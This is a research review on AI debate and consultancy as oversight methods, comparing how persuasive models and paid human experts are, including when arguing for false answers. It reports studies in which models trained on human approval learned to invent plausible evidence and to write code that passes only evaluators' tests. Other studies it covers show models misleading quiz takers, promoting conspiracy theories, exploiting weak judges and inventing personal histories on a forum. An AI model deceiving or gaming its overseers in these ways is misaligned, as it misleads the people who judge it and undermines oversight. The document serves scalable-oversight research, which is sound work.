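Training can change which arguments a model produces, as months of practice can for a person. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, first trained a small version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to imitate debates by the New York participants and by GPT-4. The model then debated copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two speeches, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate after each one. Training pushed the model towards the speech that left a judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts, more confident in the answer the model was defending.

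The reward formula mattered, as it does when paying people. Arnesen and colleagues trained one model to maximize the judge's confidence and another to maximize the logarithm of that confidence, which was also the basis of the New York debaters' leaderboard scores. The model trained on the logarithm won only 41% of its debates against the other. The logarithm penalizes heavy defeats severely, which may have made the model too cautious, but they didn't test that explanation.

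Before this training, the model won 31% of debates against versions of itself from different stages, and afterwards 67%. Judges became about 4 percentage points more accurate. The trained debater quoted nearly twice as much of the story, which probably helped the judge. A consultant trained in the same way quoted less than before, and nearly all the quotes in its second speech repeated those in its first. Its tricks also carried over less well to another model judge than the debater's did.

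The judge sided with the consultant in 36% of cases before training and 50% afterwards, while accuracy showed no clear change. This sounds reassuring, but it implies that the false arguments became more successful. Let t be the share of true answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of false ones. With equal numbers of each,

win rate = (t + f) / 2

accuracy = (t + 1 − f) / 2.

Average accuracy in this kind of consultancy was 68%. If accuracy was the same at every win rate, the judge always accepted true answers 36 percentage points more often than false ones (t − f = 0.36). The judge would then have accepted 18% of false answers at a win rate of 36%, and 32% at a win rate of 50%. The deception rate would have risen by more than three-quarters without affecting accuracy, because the judge would also have accepted more true answers. Studies meant to set an upper bound therefore need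 to report both overall accuracy and how often false answers succeed.

Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that rebuttals influenced the judge. The judge was as accurate after debates with one speech per side as after debates with two. When the judge read side-by-side arguments from two consultants who had not seen each other's, accuracy was 75%, close to the 77% for debate. In these tests, a lie was usually less convincing because the judge also read the case for the truth, and the honest debater rarely had to expose the lie.

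### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on rewards meant to imitate human approval. Nobody told the models to deceive anyone. One model answered questions about stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to check an answer against the story, or ten minutes to test a program.

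For the reading questions, the researchers tried two rewards, one based on judgements of arguments about such stories and one based on people's general preferences between chatbot answers.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
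| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more accurate, but people approved of their answers more often. The reading model learned to invent more plausible evidence and to stop contradicting itself. The programming model learned to pass the few simple tests evaluators tend to write. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's version passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

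Wen and colleagues checked whether the evaluators had become careless. On the reading task, evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. Low effort is therefore unlikely to explain the increase in errors.

The starting model for the reading task had learned to imitate students' arguments from the New York study, so it is the closest thing here to a human baseline. But it is a small model, and its arguments are probably much less convincing than the students' own.

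The study has a serious problem, though. In a critique published by ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, researchers who re-ran the code found that training had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The model that assigned the rewards couldn't see the story. So the reading model had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and it was not rewarded for a correct answer if its argument sounded worse.

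The critics corrected these problems for the general-preference reward and also switched to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model's rewards no longer rose while its answers got worse. The critics did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or re-run the other two settings. Their result greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training on human approval makes models misleading.

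The human judgements are still useful for estimating how persuasive a false argument can be. The faulty setup accidentally rewarded a small model almost entirely for sounding right, which someone trying to elicit deception might do on purpose. People with access to the story then accepted about two-thirds of the model's wrong answers. This figure can't be compared with the freelancers' results, because the freelancers' false answers always appeared beside an argument for the true one.

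### People judging claims about science and health

Newer experiments have used topics on which judges already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, argued about statements on COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Half of the 68 human judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. The study also covered climate change claims, but only with model judges.

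Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy barely changed it, from 61.4% to 60.0%, but this small average change combines large effects in opposite directions.

| Consultant argued for | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| The true answer | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% |
| The false answer | Right | 140 | 49.3% |
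| The false answer | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

The last two rows cover the 230 sessions with a dishonest consultant. Judges gave the wrong answer in 39% of these sessions at the start and in 63% at the end. When a judge began with the right answer, GPT-4o talked them out of it about half the time.

In the New York consultancies, 40% of judges ended up choosing the false answer when a human argued for it, having started with close to even odds. GPT-4o looks like the stronger deceiver, but its task was easier because the COVID-19 judges had much less practice than the New York judges and only three rounds with a consultant that could cite scientific sources.

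In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, most debate judges had chosen the false answer before reading anything. The errors that remained after the debates are therefore a poor measure of how well Claude Opus 4.5 lied. The limit of 100 words per turn also constrained both the liar and the honest debater.

The same debates affected model judges differently. When the researchers gave the judges no prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall was not statistically significant. These differences are a reason for caution about the results of Kenton and colleagues and Arnesen and colleagues, which come entirely from model judges. Carro and colleagues also note that in other work from 2026, debaters trained on mathematics with a weaker model as judge learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

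### The same gap at very different levels

The four experiments in which people judged both debate and consultancy have one striking similarity.

| Study | Who argued | Accuracy without arguments | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2023 | Students and researchers | About 50% | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025 | GPT-4o | 63% (debate), 61% (consultancy) | 70% | 60% |
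| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% (debate), 51% (consultancy) | 58% | 49% |

In every study, judges were 9 or 10 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, even though their accuracy after debate ranged from 58% to 88%. The similarity of these gaps may be partly luck, since the margin of error in the New York study alone was about 10 points. But it fits Irving and Askell's expectation that comparisons between procedures would carry over to new systems better than the percentages themselves.

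Most of the fall in accuracy from the top of the table to the bottom is more likely due to differences in what the judges could check than to newer models being better at lying. In the two reading studies, judges knew which quotations were genuine, and debate made them 28 to 34 points more accurate than they would have been without arguments. In the other two studies, they had no such check on the facts, and the gain was 7 to 16 points. Khan and colleagues had warned that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the false answer was true.

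To separate the two explanations, researchers could give Claude Opus 4.5 the reading questions from 2024, with the same quotation labels and similar judges. If accuracy stayed near 88%, the subject and the labels would explain most of the fall. If it dropped well below that, the newer model would probably be the better deceiver. If researchers also paid people well to write arguments for the same judges, they could compare the model with human deceivers.

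### Are the models trying?

A model that has to defend a false answer sometimes undermines its own case. *AI Debate Stability* (2024), a project report from a course on AI safety, describes this problem in debates about abstract algebra. The project found a prompting method that avoided most of these self-defeating arguments. Without it, a judge could have found the truth easily because the model had revealed it, as GPT-4 sometimes did in New York.

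This weakness could make debate look better than it is. Khan and colleagues found that true answers were easier to defend than false ones, as the original debate proposal assumes. But a model trained to be honest would argue better for the truth even if lying were inherently no harder. Researchers on the algebra project worried that the advantage might disappear with an actively deceptive model.

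The results for stronger debaters are some evidence that honesty training doesn't fully explain the honest side's advantage. If it did, choosing among sixteen drafts should have helped the dishonest side catch up. That happened in consultancy, but in debate the honest side pulled further ahead. An opponent who can point out lies may therefore give the honest side a real advantage. However, all sixteen drafts came from the same honesty-trained model, so a model trained to deceive might have written much better lies.

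Models can also hold back in a subtler way when they argue against their own views. On subjective questions, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) compared models' arguments for positions they had favoured with their arguments for positions they had not. The models were more persuasive when defending their own positions, but in direct comparisons their arguments against those positions received higher marks for quality, especially for clarity and relevance. Marks for quality are therefore a poor guide to how persuasive an argument is, which is another reason to treat the freelancers' grades with caution.

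### When models are willing to mislead

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, checked directly whether the models were trying to persuade. They asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed the theory with a model instructed to argue for or against it. In most versions, the prompt allowed the model to lie. Another model read the start of each conversation and recorded whether the first model had tried to persuade the person in the assigned direction.

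| Model | Attempts when told to promote the theory | Change in belief when promoting | Change in belief when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | 85% | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | −25.3 |

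GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them, and its standard safeguards made almost no difference. This suggests that companies' honesty training doesn't always stop a model from arguing persuasively for false claims. However, debunking shifted the beliefs of 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion.

These conversations were consultancies, since nobody argued the other side, but the participants were not much like judges. They had picked theories they already half believed, and unlike the judges in the oversight experiments, they had no question to answer correctly. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief in the theory fell below its starting level, which suggests that an honest opponent would have removed much of the effect.

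Instructing GPT-4o to use only true claims reduced the effect of promotion by about two-thirds, partly because the model argued for the theory less often. It did not argue for the theory in about 15% of these conversations, and in those belief fell by 14 points. In the rest, belief rose by about 8 points, still roughly two-thirds of the standard model's effect. Much of the persuasion therefore did not depend on false claims. The model could select true facts and leave out their context, as some of the freelancers did.

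Costello and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, which tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations when told to. It argued against the theory in most of the others, and belief fell by 14 points on average. This fall does not show that people resisted a capable deceiver, because in most conversations the model did not try to deceive them. The researchers did not remove GPT-5.2's safeguards, as they had with GPT-4o, so the result does not set an upper limit on how well it could mislead people if it tried.

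## Do models still win when people are well paid and trained?

Two large experiments have compared how well people and models persuade the same audience, and paid the people for results. In a 2025 quiz, crowd workers competing for a small bonus talked fewer people into wrong answers than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. In 2026, even champion debaters with weeks of preparation and prizes of up to £1,000 changed people's political opinions less than models did. The debaters matched the models only when the researchers limited the models to human speed and shorter messages.

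### A quiz with an adviser who might be lying

Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, recruited 1,242 Americans through Prolific, a platform for online studies. (They later revised the paper and retitled it *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*.) Most took a quiz of ten questions with two options each, and the other 354 were assigned to influence them in a live chat. Each quiz taker was paired with either one of these people or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, except for 180 who had no partner.

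For each question, a random draw decided whether the partner had to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The partner knew which answer was right, except on questions about the future, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks, where the partner saw only the recent trend. Quiz takers knew that the advice "may or may not be helpful", and the most accurate of them also won £10. The set-up was therefore a short consultancy, with two to three minutes per question and no text to quote from.

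The main measure was the compliance rate, the share of questions on which the quiz taker gave the answer the persuader was assigned to argue for.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | People |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance when arguing for a false answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Compliance when arguing for a true answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Quiz takers' accuracy after arguments for false answers | 55.1% | 62.4% |
| Quiz takers' accuracy after arguments for true answers | 82.4% | 78.0% |

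Compliance and accuracy don't quite match because, for questions about the future, the researchers judged compliance by the recent trend and accuracy by what later happened.

Quiz takers without a partner got 70.2% right, so many of those who "complied" with a false answer would have chosen it anyway. From that baseline, people's lies lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points and Claude's by 15.1. On this measure the model was about twice as effective, a bigger difference than in the compliance rates.

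People also raised accuracy by 7.8 points when they argued for the truth. If reluctance to lie had held them back badly, their lies should have had less effect than their honest advice. The comparison is imperfect because accuracy had more room to fall from 70% than to rise. Still, people don't seem to have minded lying about a quiz answer very much when the researchers allowed it.

### What the £10 bonus paid for

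Schoenegger and colleagues call their comparison highly incentivised. Everyone received £5 for about half an hour, and the 50 most persuasive people earned another £10. That bonus was an improvement on earlier studies that paid persuaders nothing for success, but it was still a small reward for trying harder.

About one in seven persuaders won the bonus. The average persuader succeeded on six of their ten questions, and if the scores followed a bell curve, a bonus required about eight. Working hard enough to succeed on one more question on average would have raised a persuader's chance of the bonus from 14% to about 29%, an increase worth roughly £1.50 for 20 to 30 minutes of chatting.

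Luck weakened the incentive further, because true answers were much easier to argue for than false ones but counted the same. A persuader of average skill could expect about seven successes with seven true answers and about five with three. A skilled liar who drew few true answers would often have finished behind a mediocre one who drew many.

The scheme did avoid one flaw in the freelancers' pay. Every question lasted at least two minutes whatever the persuader did, so writing a careful message didn't keep anyone from starting another paid task.

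### Fourteen words

Over a whole chat about one question, human advisers wrote about 14 words on average and Claude wrote about 70. In one published example, quiz takers had to choose whether New Zealand or the fictitious New Tasmania lies southeast of Australia. The human adviser, arguing for the truth, wrote "new Zealand sounds better" and, when asked how confident they were, "very". Claude told its quiz taker that New Zealand is across the Tasman Sea and that New Tasmania doesn't exist.

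Other people made more effort. One adviser had to convince a quiz taker that Darwin's ship was not called the Beagle. The adviser said that Darwin had sailed on the Terrier, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog, and when the quiz taker resisted, claimed to have read all the letters between Darwin and the captain. This bold lie and its invented evidence took about 35 words. Claude's lies were similar but held up better under questioning. It claimed that Luther was the reformer's first name and, when asked for sources, invented a monastery register that listed him as "Brother Luther".

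Fourteen words could be a sign of low effort, slow typing or both. The debaters in the 2026 study, who had strong reasons to write quickly, averaged 54 words in 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute, including the time to read and think. If each side had half of a two- to three-minute chat, a persuader had 60 to 90 seconds, enough for 34 to 51 words at that pace. So the crowd workers could probably have written two or three times as much, which points to low effort. But even at the debaters' pace they would have fallen well short of 70 words, so typing speed would have limited them too.

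The debaters were unusually fluent, and crowd workers also had to think of a plausible lie on the spot. The crowd workers may therefore have written less partly because they lacked ideas, a third explanation that is harder to measure. Claude was not writing at its limit either, because its instructions were to write very short, casual messages with the occasional typo. The instructions also described lying to the other player as "part of the fun".

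### A lead that shrank

On the first question, Claude's compliance rate was about 13 points higher than people's. Claude's rate then fell by about one point with each further question while people's stayed level, so by the tenth question its lead had shrunk to about four points.

Schoenegger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the decline comes from how Claude writes. Claude repeated itself more, with 5.3 recurring turns of phrase per adviser compared with 3.1 for people. If quiz takers were learning to discount its style, a longer quiz might have erased Claude's lead, unless it was told to vary that style. It seems less likely that the decline came from quiz takers realising they were talking to a machine. Although 91% of Claude's partners realised this, 51% of those with a human partner also thought it was an AI, and they were no less compliant than the rest.

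The researchers then ran a follow-up with DeepSeek V3, an open model from China, and 559 new participants. They hired no new human persuaders, so DeepSeek can only be compared with the persuaders from the original experiment, and only on the two types of trivia question that both experiments used.

| | Compliance with false answers | Compliance with true answers |
|---|---|---|
| People (original experiment) | 28.2% | 89.8% |
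| DeepSeek V3 (follow-up) | 34.7% | 91.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original experiment) | 40.0% | 94.0% |

DeepSeek's lead of 6.5 points on false answers suggests that the result isn't specific to Claude. But nobody randomly assigned quiz takers to DeepSeek or a person, so differences between the two groups could explain some of the gap.

Models also did better than people in a newer contest on questions with right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the experiment that compared model and human advisers, participants trusted models 83% of the time and people 65%. The human advisers were other participants in the study, so this result, like the quiz, is weak evidence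 about trained persuaders.

Jones and colleagues also found that people were less likely to follow a consistently wrong model when they saw the right answer after each conversation. With this feedback, participants followed the wrong model 21% of the time and a consistently right one 67% of the time. Without it, the wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%.

Quiz takers grew more resistant to Claude even though they, too, learned the right answers only at the end. The difficulty of the questions may explain the difference. People working alone got 70% of the quiz right, so quiz takers could sometimes tell that Claude was wrong. Jones and colleagues used much harder questions, with an average accuracy of 47%, which gave people less chance to notice a lie unaided. That is closer to the situation of a judge supervising work they can't check.

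### From crowd workers to world champions

The quiz left open whether better persuaders would have beaten the model. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five groups of people with increasing skill, reward or preparation. The study, a collaboration between the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and others, covered almost 19,000 conversations.

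Participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a person or a model, without knowing which, for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A persuader's effect is how much further participants moved towards the persuader's position than people who had chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed a prompt that told them to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

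| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Rewards for results | Preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 | £10 for the top 10% | None | 4.7 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 | About £8 per conversation, plus prizes | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | Prizes only | 7 days' notice | 6.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | About £8.50 per conversation, plus prizes | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
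| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | £30 | About £10 per conversation, plus prizes | 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours of paid research, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 |
| Models | – | – | A prompt | 13.9 |

The 13.9 figure comes from the experiments with laypeople and debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues pooled these with the canvassers' experiment, the models' effect was about 12.9.

The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 Prolific workers, who had competed over three weeks and four elimination rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also voted on which policy positions everyone in the study would argue for, choosing the ones they expected to do best on. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

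The prizes were £1,000, £750, £500 and £250 for the top four in each group. The bonus per conversation was £15 multiplied by the persuader's effect as a fraction of the AI's. Someone half as persuasive as the AI earned £7.50, and someone who matched it would have earned £15. Each additional point of opinion change was worth about £1 per conversation, so persuaders who fell short of the AI still earned part of the bonus and gained from every improvement.

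This is close to a good payment scheme for deceivers, because the time was fixed, the reward depended on a measured result, and people had weeks to prepare. The main weakness was that they got little feedback. The tournament winners learned only whether they had advanced to the next round. The debaters couldn't tell from their practice conversations how persuasive they had been, and first saw their results during coaching.

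### Does the ladder show what pay can do?

Pay, selection and practice mostly rise together from one group to the next, so the table can't show how much each contributed. The largest improvement, 2.5 points, was between the random laypeople and the tournament winners. The winners had proved their skill, but they also earned twice the hourly rate, received a bonus for every conversation, competed for much larger prizes and had practised 13 times.

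The debaters were offered the same bonus and prizes as the tournament winners, and their hourly rate was only £30 instead of £24. The extra 1.1 points therefore probably came more from skill and research than from money.

Coaching comes closest to a clean test because the people and their pay stayed the same. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. They could also pick any moment in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written. Their results improved by an estimated 1.0 point after coaching (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may have helped a little or not at all.

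The canvassers are an exception to this pattern. They earned by far the highest hourly rate but had no bonus for individual conversations, and they did about as well as tournament winners, who were paid a sixth as much. This fits the earlier evidence that money has little effect when people receive it regardless of how well they do. It could also mean that canvassing skills carry over poorly to online chat.

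The ladder doesn't isolate the effect of pay, but it shows how much a study can underestimate people by hiring from the lowest rung. The random laypeople worked on nearly the same terms as the persuaders in the 2025 quiz, and the coached debaters were twice as persuasive as those laypeople. If people as skilled and motivated as the debaters had also doubled the effect of lies in the quiz, they would have lowered accuracy by about 16 points, slightly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This is only an illustration, because skill at arguing about policy may not transfer to trivia. But it shows that the quiz result doesn't establish whether the best human liars were worse than the models of early 2025.

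### Could one exceptional person beat the AI?

Group averages could hide a few people who rivalled the models, and the best deceivers matter most for an upper bound. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated a separate effect for every layperson and debater, with two estimates for each coached debater. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average. The highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI.

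These estimates are less decisive than they sound. Each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first round, so a few stubborn or agreeable partners can easily distort the results. The researchers corrected for this by pulling each person's estimate towards their group's average, so an exceptional persuader with few conversations would look nearly ordinary. In the statistical model, the debaters showed no measurable individual differences before coaching.

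Without this correction, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's average by the usual standard. If everyone had been exactly as good as the AI, chance alone would have produced about 16 such results, so there is no sign of a group of people who could beat it. To rule out even one such person, the researchers would have had to retest the top scorers over many more conversations.

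### Speed and length

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to arrive, while the models' averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. To find out how much these differences mattered, the researchers added a version of the AI that aimed for 51 words per message and waited about 92 seconds before replying.

| | Words per message | Delay | Difference from unrestricted AI (points) |
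|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | 0 |

The restricted AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The researchers limited speed and length together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

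Hackenburg and colleagues think the models win by fitting more information into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of people and models, the average number of claims predicted most of the variation in persuasiveness (R² = 0.89). The restrictions also lowered participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned (each by about 12 points out of 100) more than their ratings of how enjoyable the chat was and how well understood they felt (by 6 or 7 points).

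This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims in messages of similar length, yet it was no more persuasive, as it should have been if only the number of claims mattered. When the researchers included the restricted AI and adjusted for the number of claims, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than models, though the difference was not quite significant. People may have chosen better arguments or made up the difference in some other way. Nobody randomly varied the number of claims, so other features of long messages could also be responsible.

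The quiz study had proposed a different mechanism, the models' more confident wording. Its models used more words expressing total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", while people hedged about 40% more often. In the political conversations, the models used fewer such words of certainty than people did, and adjusting for them did not reduce the models' advantage. Models wrote much more than people in both experiments, so the volume of writing is the better candidate for a common cause.

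### Ability or effort?

No bonus could have closed this gap in live conversation. At the debaters' pace, a 294-word message would take more than eight and a half minutes to write, and the whole conversation usually lasted 14 minutes. Coaching made the debaters write longer messages, but their pace stayed at 32 to 34 words a minute. Ability, in the sense used earlier, includes how fast someone can think and type during a chat, and the people in this study seem to have been close to their limit.

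The platform's rules made that limit stricter. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep people from using AI-generated text, and people also couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A debater who had spent 16 hours on research therefore had to retype every prepared argument. In an ordinary chat window, a professional could paste a page of evidence as quickly as a model produces one.

When people have plenty of time, they can make up for writing slowly by working harder. Anyone who can write 50 good words in 90 seconds can write 300 in an hour or so, if the reward is worth it. Most oversight experiments with human deceivers gave them that kind of time. The New York debaters could take their time over each speech, and both sides had the same length limit. In a format like that, a model can't win by overwhelming the judge with claims, and a person who writes too little has usually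 chosen to. So pay should matter more in written debates than it could have in these conversations.

The tie also suggests that, at equal length, the models were about as persuasive as some of the best-trained people anyone has tested. It may understate the models' ability, because their main instruction was to provide information, a strategy that suits long messages. A model might have done better if given time to work out how best to use 50 words, for example by choosing among many drafts. The 92-second delay would have left ample time for that.

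### Changing an opinion is not hiding a fact

The 2026 study measured persuasion on political questions, where a persuader can win without saying anything false. Participants had no right answer to find, and so no reward for finding one. Persuaders didn't have to hide a decisive passage or face an opponent who could quote it. The models' main strength in these conversations was making many claims. That could become a weakness when deceiving a judge about a story, because a deceiver who makes 37 claims gives the judge more chances to catch a mistake.

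Simon's (2026) article for the news site Transformer, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. The two overlap in practice. In the political conversations, participants were almost no more likely to say their partner had "lied or made things up" when more of the partner's claims were inaccurate (r = 0.05), and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. But those participants had no particular reason to look for falsehoods, and a judge who earns money for catching them should do better.

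The quiz is better evidence about lying about facts. The model's lead in the quiz was larger for false answers than for true ones, in both compliance and accuracy. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, because quiz takers already accepted 85% of the true answers that people argued for. Even so, there is no sign in the quiz results that models lose their advantage when they have to lie.

Several critics accept that models win in the laboratory but doubt that this shows much about persuasion elsewhere. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, rates AI persuasion in the broad sense between that of an average person and an average professional, and considers the experiments contrived. In one of the tests Linch criticizes, Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers competed to persuade participants to donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model increased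 donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence, but people may behave differently with sums that matter to them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if models were superhuman persuaders, campaigns and intelligence agencies should already be using them to visible effect. Tadepalli also cites a review of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 in which models and people were about equally persuasive on average, with large differences between studies.

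The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and people's from 7.3 to 0.4.

Most of these objections matter little for oversight. A voter can ignore a chatbot, but a judge has to read the argument and gives a verdict minutes later, before its effect fades. The objection about artificial settings matters more, but such settings can also understate how persuasive a model is. Linch points to two attempts to measure GPT-4o's persuasiveness on a forum where people invite others to change their minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate the model's arguments, it ranked around the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers in Zurich secretly let it post on the forum itself, it changed people's minds about as often as users at the 98th percentile. The two studies measured different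 things, but the model in the secret experiment also invented personal histories, writing as a rape victim in one post and a trauma counsellor in another, which the laboratory versions had not needed to do.
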